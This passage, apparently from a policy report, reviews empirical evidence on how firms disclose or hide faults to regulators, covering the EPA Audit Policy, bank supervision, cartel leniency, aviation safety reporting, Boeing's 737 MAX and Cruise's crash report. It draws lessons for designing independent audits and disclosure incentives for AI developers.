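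The plants responded by polluting less. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports. When the board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than one and a half times over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

Accurate reporting therefore increased even though the regulator punished violations it learned about. The threat of punishment did not silence the auditors, because it fell mainly on the plants and the auditors no longer depended on the plants for work. But the plants themselves became no more forthcoming. Roughly three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit report, with no significant difference between the groups. Auditors reported on a fixed list of pollutants, so the experiment did not test whether anyone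 would volunteer a problem that was not on the list.

The same conflict of interest could affect the independent audits that AI firms have pledged, if the developer picks and pays the auditor. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult where few have the skills, and a new auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients, such as companies with large financial accounts. Central payment and repeat checks look easier to copy. For repeat checks, a second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of a model.

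### What firms admit and what inspectors find

A Norwegian experiment measured what firms leave out when they inspect themselves. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, studied about 2,000 firms that imported manufactured goods from Asia, such as toys, electronics and construction products, which can contain hazardous substances. The Norwegian environmental agency had given these firms little attention before 2007. It knew little about which of them broke the rules, so it chose firms at random within groups based on type, size and likely harm.

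The agency carried out 534 audits between 2008 and 2010. Of these, 420 were self-audits, in which the firm filled in a form about its products, its waste and its knowledge of the rules, and posted it back. In the other 114, an official visited and filled in the same form. The agency found at least one violation in 54% of the visits but in only 30% of the self-audits. Visits were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had about the same share of violators. The self-audits therefore found little more than half of the violators that visits would have found.

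Dishonesty does not explain all of this. Some firms may not have understood the rules, and the two methods may have been good at finding different kinds of violation. The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so nobody can tell whether firms admitted the minor ones and hid the serious ones.

The agency normally began with a warning letter and imposed formal sanctions only if the firm failed to respond. These importers were legally required to answer specific questions, and the regulator was lenient, yet many violations still went unreported. The leniency may even have contributed, because a firm that expects only a letter when it is first caught has little to fear from either confessing or keeping quiet.

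Telle also tested the effect of a threat. The agency wrote to randomly selected firms that it would carry out more audits and could report serious violations to the police. The letter had no detectable effect on compliance, which Telle attributes to the agency's habit of issuing warnings first. Actual audits did have an effect. The agency found violations at 26% of firms it had audited the year before, compared with 41% of the others. An earlier visit reduced the violation rate by 28 percentage points, and an earlier self-audit reduced it by 12.

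The firms might simply have learned to fill in the form more cleverly. The result held when Telle accounted for the type of follow-up audit, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Visits may also have worked partly by teaching, because officials usually explain the rules and suggest technical solutions during them. The experiment cannot separate the effect of teaching from the effect of enforcement.

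### Random visits and chosen ones

In Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether more inspections by the board's own staff would improve compliance (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). When they doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random, compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that inspectors already knew roughly where to go. When they chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as a normal one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter. Duflo and colleagues used a model fitted to the experiment to calculate that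 visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. That figure comes from a simulation, but the weak effect of the extra visits is consistent with it.

This is good evidence for trusting inspectors' judgement when the aim is to reduce a known harm, but weaker evidence against random visits meant to inform the regulator. Inspectors who visit only firms they suspect don't learn how common a fault is among ordinary firms, and they miss problems at firms nobody suspected. The board's information on pollution was poor despite its targeting, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An inspector of chatbots would have even less information to guide her. She could visit all the leading developers because there are only a few, but she would still have to choose which models and safeguards to examine,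 and a random choice would show her some that she had no reason to suspect.

Random inspections did more good in California. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the comparison group. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspections had not reduced sales or damaged credit ratings, contrary to a common objection from business.

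One possible reason for the difference is that Gujarat's extra visits were added to the ordinary ones, whereas the Californian study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. A first visit may matter more than a second, and the Norwegian results fit that idea. The Californian study measured injuries and their cost, but it did not test whether employers were candid with inspectors about hazards that the inspectors would otherwise have missed.

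### Limits for AI oversight

The experimenters could measure concealment only because they could find out the truth. In the laboratory, the computer recorded every accident. In Gujarat, a college could take a second sample from the same outlet and compare it with a legal limit. No such limit exists for a chatbot filter, which may fail in ways nobody has thought to list. A second test may also give a different result because the model's answers vary or the company has since updated the model. To check a developer's answers as the colleges checked the auditors, a regulator would need access to a fixed version of the model and an agreed test. Even then, it would catch only the faults the test covers.

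The laboratory experiments also left out the ratchet effect, since a student who reported an accident started the next round under the same rules. Each student decided alone, whereas in a large company an engineer knows about a fault and a lawyer decides what to disclose.

None of these experiments varied the inspector's purpose alone. Murphy and Stranlund changed the price of disclosure, and Friesen and Gangadharan changed the question participants were asked. In Norway the main comparison was between forms completed by firms and by officials, while the reform in Gujarat changed whom the auditors depended on. Sanctions remained possible in all of them, so the studies compare ways of running enforcement inspections, not enforcement with exploration.

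A direct test would send the same inspectors, with the same questions and powers, to a random sample of firms. The inspectors would promise half the firms that nothing the firms disclosed could lead to a fine, and compare both groups' answers with independent tests. There are too few leading AI developers for such an experiment to give a clear result. There are enough deployers, such as recruiters and banks that use AI to screen applicants, but they often know much less about a model's faults than its developer does.

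## Statistical studies of inspected and self-reporting firms

Regulators' records cover many years and large firms with real money at stake, which the experiments could not do. Most of the research uses records from the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations of pollution law.

### The terms of the Audit Policy

According to the EPA, a civil penalty for pollution in the United States generally has two parts. The "gravity" part reflects how serious the breach was, and the other part recovers what the firm saved by not complying. The agency waives the whole gravity part for a firm that meets nine conditions. It can still collect the savings, so a firm should not be able to profit by breaking a rule and then reporting itself.

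*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) lists the conditions for penalty relief. The firm must have found the breach through an audit or a compliance programme, not through legally required monitoring. It must report within 21 days (ten days until 2000), and before the agency announces an inspection or anyone gives notice of a lawsuit. It must then repair the damage within 60 days, prevent a repeat and hand over any documents the agency requests. A similar breach at the same site in the past three years rules a firm out, as does serious harm. A firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty. The agency also does not recommend criminal prosecution of firms that report in good faith, as long as nobody was actually harmed.

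The discount can be large. The telephone company GTE reported that it had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 of its sites. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that the agency waived $2.38 million and collected $52,264. It also notes critics' objection that the policy is only guidance to officials, so a firm that reports has no enforceable right to the discount.

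Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA between 1995 and 2020, according to agency figures in EHS Daily Advisor, which is few for a scheme that covers about a million sites. In 2001, only 325 of the 631,000 hazardous waste facilities in Stafford's data disclosed any violations. Regulators inspected about 3% of the facilities that year and found violations at a third of those. The violation rate among uninspected facilities was surely lower, but even if it was only a tenth as high, about 20,000 of them had violations to report.

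### Which firms report

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy after recent enforcement and where they had an offer of immunity. Stafford's results were similar. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had inspected them in more of the previous five years, and less likely if they had not been inspected at all in that time. A state law giving immunity from civil penalties roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing, though only from about 0.02% to 0.04%.

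Some states offered privilege instead, which keeps a firm's audit documents out of court. Stafford found no sign that this increased disclosure, but Innes and Guerrero, in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, found that privilege tended to reduce pollution. Both results make sense if privilege encourages firms to find and fix faults without telling anyone. This would benefit people living near a factory, but it would not help a regulator learn about faults.

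*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure, which conflicts with Stafford's finding. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but whose violations had come to light. The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. Companies with known violations had probably had more contact with regulators than most, which would hide any effect of that contact. Stafford compared disclosers with all regulated facilities, most of which no inspector had visited for years.

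Her comparison has the opposite problem. A facility can disclose only if it has a violation, and inspectors concentrate on facilities that are likely to have one. Part of the link between inspection and disclosure may therefore arise only because dirtier facilities have more violations to disclose. This objection applies less to the effect of immunity, because a state's law covers clean and dirty facilities alike, although states that pass such laws may differ from others in other ways.

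### Whether self-reporters improve

Stafford found that a typical hazardous waste facility with a recent violation on record had a 0.22% chance of disclosing, compared with 0.01% for one without. These figures do not support a simple version of the idea that firms that report are better run than firms that do not.

In a working-paper version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tried to remove such differences by matching. They compared each of 688 self-reporting facilities subject to the Clean Air Act with facilities in the same industry that had not self-reported but had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They then followed both groups for up to five years.

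The study measured performance by counting accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks. After a facility reported itself, its releases fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, or about one fewer release every three years. The improvement came from facilities with clean records, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by 7% at facilities with past violations, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

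Matching cannot account for unobserved differences between facilities. A new plant manager who cares about safety might report an old violation and also replace the leaking tanks, in which case self-reporting did not cause the improvement. The facilities also measured and reported their own releases. If self-reporters became more careful about recording leaks, the true improvement was larger than 20%, but if they understated releases to protect their reputation, it was smaller.

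Other evidence on the policy is less favourable. Among 178 chemical plants, emissions followed similar trends whether or not a plant had used the policy, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions. Later work by Short, summarised in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, may help explain the mixed results. She found that firms that promised to police themselves complied better only under certain conditions, and that monitoring them was more effective than warning them.

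*The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants cut their emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the whole state by about two-thirds the following year, largely through its effect on other plants, while one additional inspection did little. These studies measure compliance, though, and a firm can comply better without becoming more candid.

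### Whether regulators reward them

The Audit Policy does not promise fewer inspections, and officials disagreed about how to treat firms that used it. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see a disclosure as a warning sign. One inspector said a disclosure would make her less suspicious of a firm. Another said it would make him more suspicious, since a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others.

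Self-reporting firms got fewer inspections. Toffel and Short found that inspections fell by 17% overall, while Stafford found that a disclosure reduced the chance of inspection in the following year by about four-fifths. Their findings differ most for facilities with poor records.

| Facility's record | Toffel and Short (air pollution) | Stafford (hazardous waste) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23% fewer inspections | Chance of inspection fell from 1.57% to 0.12% |
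| Poor | No detectable change | Chance of inspection fell from 15.33% to 0.08% |

If Stafford is right, a firm with a bad record could almost escape inspection for a year by confessing to something, whereas Toffel and Short's results suggest that regulators were not misled by such confessions. Both could be right, because the studies cover different pollution programmes. But Stafford's estimate, which covers the effect of one year's disclosures on the next year's inspections, depends on the assumption that state immunity laws affect disclosure without affecting inspection. A fall from 15% to almost zero is also hard to believe when some inspectors regarded disclosure as a reason for suspicion. Toffel and Short's estimate seems the safer guide to the size of the reward for disclosure. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) again concluded that regulators treated self-reports as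 a sign of effective self-policing and moved inspections elsewhere.

### Trivial confessions

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested in a 2004 article that some firms may have reported minor violations to distract the agency from serious ones. They compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found through standard enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of the others. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in an ordinary administrative case. Disclosed violations also drew lower fines under almost every statute, so differences between statutes do not explain the gap.

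The agency did not really dispute this. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working?* (2008), the agency said in 2008 that many of the reports so far had concerned minor paperwork, although a few serious cases had led to multimillion-dollar fines. It introduced new incentives for companies that had recently bought a facility, partly hoping to learn of more serious problems. New owners are a promising source of such reports because they have good reason to inspect what they bought and can blame the previous owner for what they find.

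But the terms of the discount would produce the same pattern, so the figures do not show that firms were being cunning. Suppose the gravity part makes up a share *x* of the total fine *F*, and the chance of detection is *p*. A firm that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*), while one that stays silent expects to pay *pF*, so a firm reports if *x* is at least 1 − *p*. With a one-in-five chance of detection, it reports only if the gravity part is at least 80% of the fine, however large the fine is. Nearly all of the fine for not filing a form is gravity (98% in GTE's case), because the firm saves very little by not filing. A firm that did without pollution equipment saved a great deal, and would have to pay all of that back even if it reported.

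Pfaff and Sanchirico offered other innocent explanations. Paperwork failures may be cheaper to find, and a firm that admits to illegal emissions may face private lawsuits that the agency cannot prevent. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, although the agency has refused a discount for that reason fewer than a dozen times. A missing report can also matter, because fire crews need to know which chemicals are in a building.

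Toffel and Short provide the best evidence against the charge that facilities disclose minor violations to cover for serious ones. If the charge were true, accidental releases should have risen after facilities disclosed violations, or at least not fallen. Releases fell at facilities with clean records and did not detectably rise at the rest. This does not rule out deception by some firms, particularly over deliberate violations that would not show up as accidents. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested a direct test: the agency would convince firms in some areas that disclosure would not affect their chance of inspection. If those firms then largely stopped disclosing minor violations, they had probably been doing so to avoid inspectors.

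An AI regulator that copied the Audit Policy would face the same difficulty. A developer that skipped three months of safety testing to release a model early may have gained far more than one that filed its documentation late. If the regulator insists on recovering the gain, developers will mostly report late filings, but if it waives the gain, skipping the tests becomes profitable.

### Stricter bank supervisors

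Bank supervision gives researchers a better way to deal with selection, because the law sometimes changes a bank's supervisor on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining. Both apply identical rules, and neither the bank nor the supervisor chooses when to switch, so the researchers could compare the same bank under each supervisor.

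According to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks reported worse asset quality while federal supervisors were in charge. Federal supervisors probably got a less flattering account of the same bank, either because it admitted to more bad loans when it expected a stricter examiner or because the examiner made it do so. A bank's loans are unlikely to go bad each time federal examiners arrive and recover each time they leave.

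In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) studied corrections to call reports, the financial statements that banks regularly file with regulators. They measured how strictly each regulator enforced the rules on capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses. Strict regulators were more likely to require corrections, particularly from riskier banks and before a downturn. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the data covered 2001 to 2010, and the corrections that mattered most were for errors that had inflated a bank's capital.

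A correction is an awkward measure of candour, because it shows that the original report was wrong. Strict regulators may have caught more errors without making banks any more honest. If their strictness also deterred false reports, there would have been fewer errors to correct, and the study would understate the benefit of strictness. Both bank studies do show that tough regulators can improve the accuracy of compulsory reports when examiners can look at the loans themselves. Neither tests whether a bank would volunteer a problem that its examiners had not thought to ask about.

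Evidence on voluntary corrections is less encouraging for strict regulators. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily restated their earnings. Companies were more likely to restate voluntarily in response to informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal sanctions. This fits the distinction between answering truthfully and volunteering information, but the number of restatements is small, and the companies may have restated because they expected to be caught.

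### A race to confess

Cartel law deliberately uses pressure between firms. Companies that secretly fix prices are all guilty of the same offence, and each holds evidence against the others. In August 1993 the US Department of Justice revised a leniency programme that, according to Connor (2018), had long been ineffective. The revision offered immunity to individuals as well as companies. Only the first cartel member to confess can escape punishment, so each has a reason to confess before the others do.

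*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined every cartel indictment and similar charge in the United States over 20 years. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller used a model to infer their number from the discovered ones. Discoveries should rise soon after leniency begins if it improves detection, and later fall below their original level if it also deters new cartels. The US data were consistent with both effects. But the inference depends on the model, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s could have produced some of the same pattern.

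European evidence is less clear. Harrington (2012) contrasts Miller's result with a study by Brenner, who found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder. Brenner's data ended in 2003, so they could show little about an important revision in 2002. Leniency can also prompt trivial confessions. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, showed in a formal model that companies colluding on several products might set up a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and confess to it to protect the valuable ones.

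AI developers could have a similar race only if they shared a fault and expected punishment for it. Suppose two companies' chatbot filters both fail in long conversations. The fine is £10 million, reporting costs £3 million with a discount, and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding each fault unaided. Staying silent costs £2 million on average, so neither company reports. But if one does, the regulator knows what to test, and the other's chance of detection rises to, say, nine in ten. If only the first to report gets the discount, each company should report if it sees more than a one-in-seven chance that the other will. If the discount stays open to both, each can wait for the other to report, so there is no race.

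The Audit Policy kept its discount open to firms that reported later, and after GTE's settlement ten other telecommunications companies reached agreements covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities. So firms may come forward after another has done so, even without a reward for being first. An AI regulator would probably want these later reports too, since each developer's tests reveal something different about a shared fault. Offering other developers a smaller discount for a short period after the first report would keep some of the pressure to report quickly without discouraging later reports.

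The comparison with cartels is still loose. A developer usually has no inside proof of a rival's fault, and if the fault breaks no rule, there is no punishment to escape. Racing to report also makes reports less complete. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What the Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure* reports that, according to lawyers, American prosecutors want all the relevant facts very early, often before a company has finished its own investigation. An engineer who has just found a fault in a filter may need weeks to work out its cause and how many users it affected. A regulator that rewards speed should expect a thin first report and require a fuller one later.

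## Safety regulators: protected reporting and its failures

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

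The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, started a voluntary reporting programme the following April. It soon decided that the space agency NASA should receive the reports, because anonymity would encourage more people to report and NASA has no power over a pilot's licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

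### How the reporting system works

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens next:

1. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it on with the names still attached, to the Department of Justice or the accident investigators, and to the FAA.
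2. For any other report, an analyst can use the identity strip on the form to contact the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
4. Staff delete everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report.
5. Urgent hazards then go to the FAA and others who can act on them. Some of the remaining reports go into a public database, though the FAA's *Business Rules* put the share at less than 20%.

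The reporter gets two protections. The first is that the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The second applies when the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft stray. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can use the returned strip to prove that they sent a report to NASA within ten days.

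This waiver covers only inadvertent violations. It excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence, and anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years cannot use it. A pilot who uses it once may therefore be unable to use it again for five years.

NASA says the system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Since 1976 it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In June 2025, Wiles reported in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that some pilots feared cuts, but that their association had been told the review under way was routine.

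These numbers show that people use the scheme, but not how much pilots leave out. Pilots probably file some reports as insurance, since they have more reason to want the receipt when they think a controller noticed their mistake. NASA accepts that nobody can count the accidents a report prevented, but it credits the reports with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity on the flight deck during critical phases of flight.

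That rule also suggests why the ratchet effect is hardly a problem for the scheme. A pilot who admits to being distracted by conversation may help bring about a rule against conversation, but the rule places little burden on that pilot. If a report leads to new equipment or training, the airline or manufacturer pays.

### Correction before punishment

In 2015 the FAA extended some of this leniency to violations that its own inspectors find. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, inspectors respond to honest mistakes with counselling, training or a change of procedure. *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022) lists flawed procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding and diminished skills among the causes the agency prefers to correct. The agency reserves legal enforcement for intentional or reckless conduct, unacceptable risks and people who refuse to correct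 problems, but may also use it for repeated violations.

Inspectors already had some freedom to respond informally, but they first had to work through eight criteria and a risk rating. *Aviation Safety* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that warning letters and similar administrative actions fell from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000 between 2012 and 2019. Fines, suspensions and other legal actions fell only slightly, so the programme mostly replaced letters with conversations and the threat of legal action changed little.

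Officials in six of the seven field offices that GAO interviewed said cooperation had become easier. That is encouraging, but it reflects only inspectors' impressions of firms' behaviour at a few offices. GAO also found that the FAA had not tested whether the programme improved safety or openness. Nearly five years later, in June 2025, GAO found that some FAA offices still could not measure how well the programme maintained compliance.

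Politicians have also put the policy under pressure. After a near-collision in Chicago in February 2025, the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, said that pilots who disobey controllers should lose their licences. Aviation Week's *Point Of Law*, a column by an aviation lawyer, replied that harsh enforcement would cost more and discourage cooperation. It also noted that the programme rests on internal guidance, which the FAA can change without the full rulemaking procedure.

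The FAA has already changed course on drones. Under a bulletin of 21 January 2026, inspectors must take legal action on most drone violations and can no longer settle them by correction (Federal Register, 2026). In April the agency began offering some first-time violators a reduced penalty or a shorter suspension if they accept liability and give up their right to appeal. The FAA already knows about these violations, so it saves time but learns nothing new. A drone operator who spoke freely to an inspector in 2025, expecting advice, would be unwise to do so now. The restriction on using NASA reports is harder to undo because it is part of federal regulations.

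### What Boeing left out

While the FAA was moving towards cooperation, Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than the older 737's, which made the nose pitch up in one kind of extreme high-speed turn. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down automatically. Two separate FAA groups needed to know about MCAS, one that judged whether the aircraft was airworthy and another that decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need.

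Boeing wanted the second group to require no more than Level B training, which a pilot could finish in a few hours on a tablet. The next important step up, Level D, required sessions in a full-flight simulator. The Department of Justice's 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing contains facts that the company admitted.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA's training group |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | MCAS works only in the high-speed turn | Boeing explains this accurately |
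| Later | Engineers extend MCAS to nearly the whole speed range and tell the airworthiness group | Nobody tells the training group |
| August 2016 | Staff celebrate the training decision | Provisionally approves Level B |
| 15 November 2016 | The chief technical pilot sees MCAS working at low speed in a simulator | An official asks about the session, and the pilot does not mention it |
| November 2016 and January 2017 | The pilot asks the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report | Agrees, still believing that MCAS works only in the extreme turn |
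| July 2017 | Boeing has been sending airlines drafts that omit MCAS | Publishes the report without MCAS |

On the day of the simulator session, Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them. At that point it was an honest mistake, and they could have corrected it with an email. Boeing admitted that from then on the two men concealed what they knew. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

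In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft caused MCAS to force their noses down, and 346 people died in the crashes.

Boeing's motive fits the ratchet effect better than it fits fear of a fine. The software change broke no rule that the training group enforced, but disclosing it might have led to a demand for simulator training. Prosecutors calculated that Boeing saved $243.6 million by avoiding that training. The pressure on the chief technical pilot also came from his employer. In 2014 he wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, he would take the blame for costing the company tens of millions of dollars.

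The settlement totaled about $2.5 billion: a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. That is roughly ten times the saving, so staying silent made financial sense only if Boeing put the chance of such an outcome below about one in ten. The two employees probably never made that calculation. Boeing got no credit for voluntary disclosure and only partial credit for cooperation, which prosecutors said began six months into their investigation.

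The threat of prosecution later proved weak. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to make promised changes, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution over 737 Max crashes*. A new deal in May 2025 still let the company avoid prosecution, and a judge dismissed the case that November.

### Delegation and the regulator's ignorance

The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that designs meet its requirements. This gives the agency more expertise than it could afford to hire, but makes its knowledge depend on people the manufacturer pays. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one such employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation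 of MCAS, which were central causes of both crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them properly, and the employee did not pass them to the FAA.

The FAA could have worked out more from the information it had. Its airworthiness staff knew that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but its training staff, who reported to different managers, did not. Being open with one office was therefore of limited use, because nobody made sure the information reached the other. The agency also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

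The FAA's own experts also had trouble being heard. The committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against them. In a draft internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report such concerns.

The Justice Department said the deception was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, but the committee found a "culture of concealment" and gave other examples. Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning that a warning light for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of them. One of its test pilots had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, which the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

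The Justice Department was explaining why it had settled, and Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so each had some reason to favor its own account. The committee's broader account seems more convincing, because the warning light and the simulator test had nothing to do with the two employees' dealings with the training group. Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator test, though the committee argued that it should have had one. The committee also noted that both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. An enforcement inspection that checked only whether the design met the rules might have passed it.

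### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, left out a fact the morning after an accident, whereas Boeing withheld one before any accident. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

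Cruise staff met federal and state officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the whole video without explaining it. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed, although more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive.

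Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Cruise's first written reports did not mention the dragging, an omission that a bad connection cannot explain. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

| Authority | Penalty |
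|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, June 2024 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million and closer reporting, September 2024 |
| Department of Justice | $500,000, November 2024 |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, little for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. California had based the suspension partly on the misrepresentation, so a permit that depends on the regulator's trust can be a stronger incentive to be candid than fines.

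Detection was also unusually easy because cameras had recorded the crash, and the several agencies investigating it could compare what Cruise had told each of them. The FAA's two groups could have compared what Boeing told each of them, but they did not.

### Two British laws that separate learning from blame

NASA's scheme relies on voluntary reports. Two recent British laws let investigators compel evidence, and they keep the investigators' work separate from decisions about blame.

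The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023 and examines safety incidents in English health care. It can enter premises, demand documents and require people to attend interviews, and obstructing or knowingly misleading it is an offence. Its reports may not assign blame or liability. The Act also generally forbids the body to disclose unpublished material from its investigations, a protection officials call a "safe space". If a nurse admits to misreading a label, for example, the interview notes should not reach the nurse's employer or a professional tribunal.

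The body can disclose material from the safe space when its own investigation requires it, when someone may have committed an offence against the investigation, or when it needs to warn someone who can act on a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone else who wants the material disclosed has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations, including the risk that people will stop talking. This applies to coroners too, after Parliament dropped a proposal to give them direct access. Campaigners for injured patients objected that the secrecy could keep families from learning what happened. The Act leaves in place hospitals' separate duty to be open with patients, but this only partly answers the objection, since a hospital may not know what its staff told the investigators.

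This arrangement may soon change. In July 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to move the body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers and can prosecute them. The plan was to keep it as a separate branch. The move would still have one organisation both receive admissions of error and impose penalties, which the FAA sought to avoid in 1975 when it gave its reports to NASA. A legal barrier inside the Commission could protect the interview notes equally well, but a nurse deciding whether to speak may notice only that the letter came from the Commission.

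The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability. Like the health investigators, they can compel evidence, so they carry out exploratory inspections that a company cannot refuse.

The limits on blame apply only to the inspectors. Police can investigate the same crash, and the government can fine the company behind the vehicle or withdraw its authorisation. The Act also makes it an offence for such a company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances. The penalty is heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. A company in Cruise's position would therefore face a no-blame inspection and possibly a separate prosecution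 for what it left out. In 2025 ministers said they aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so there is little record to judge yet.

### Mistakes by people and faults in products

Protection from a fine removes most of the risk for a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude, but only a small part of the risk for a manufacturer that discloses a fault in its product. The pilot's error is over and made the pilot no money, and NASA can remove the name without losing the lesson. The manufacturer may have to redesign the product, delay sales, retrain its customers and pay compensation, and nobody can describe the fault usefully without identifying the product. The FAA's *Compliance and Enforcement Actions (CEA)* (2023) describes a separate procedure for voluntary disclosures used by the agency's branch for manufacturers.

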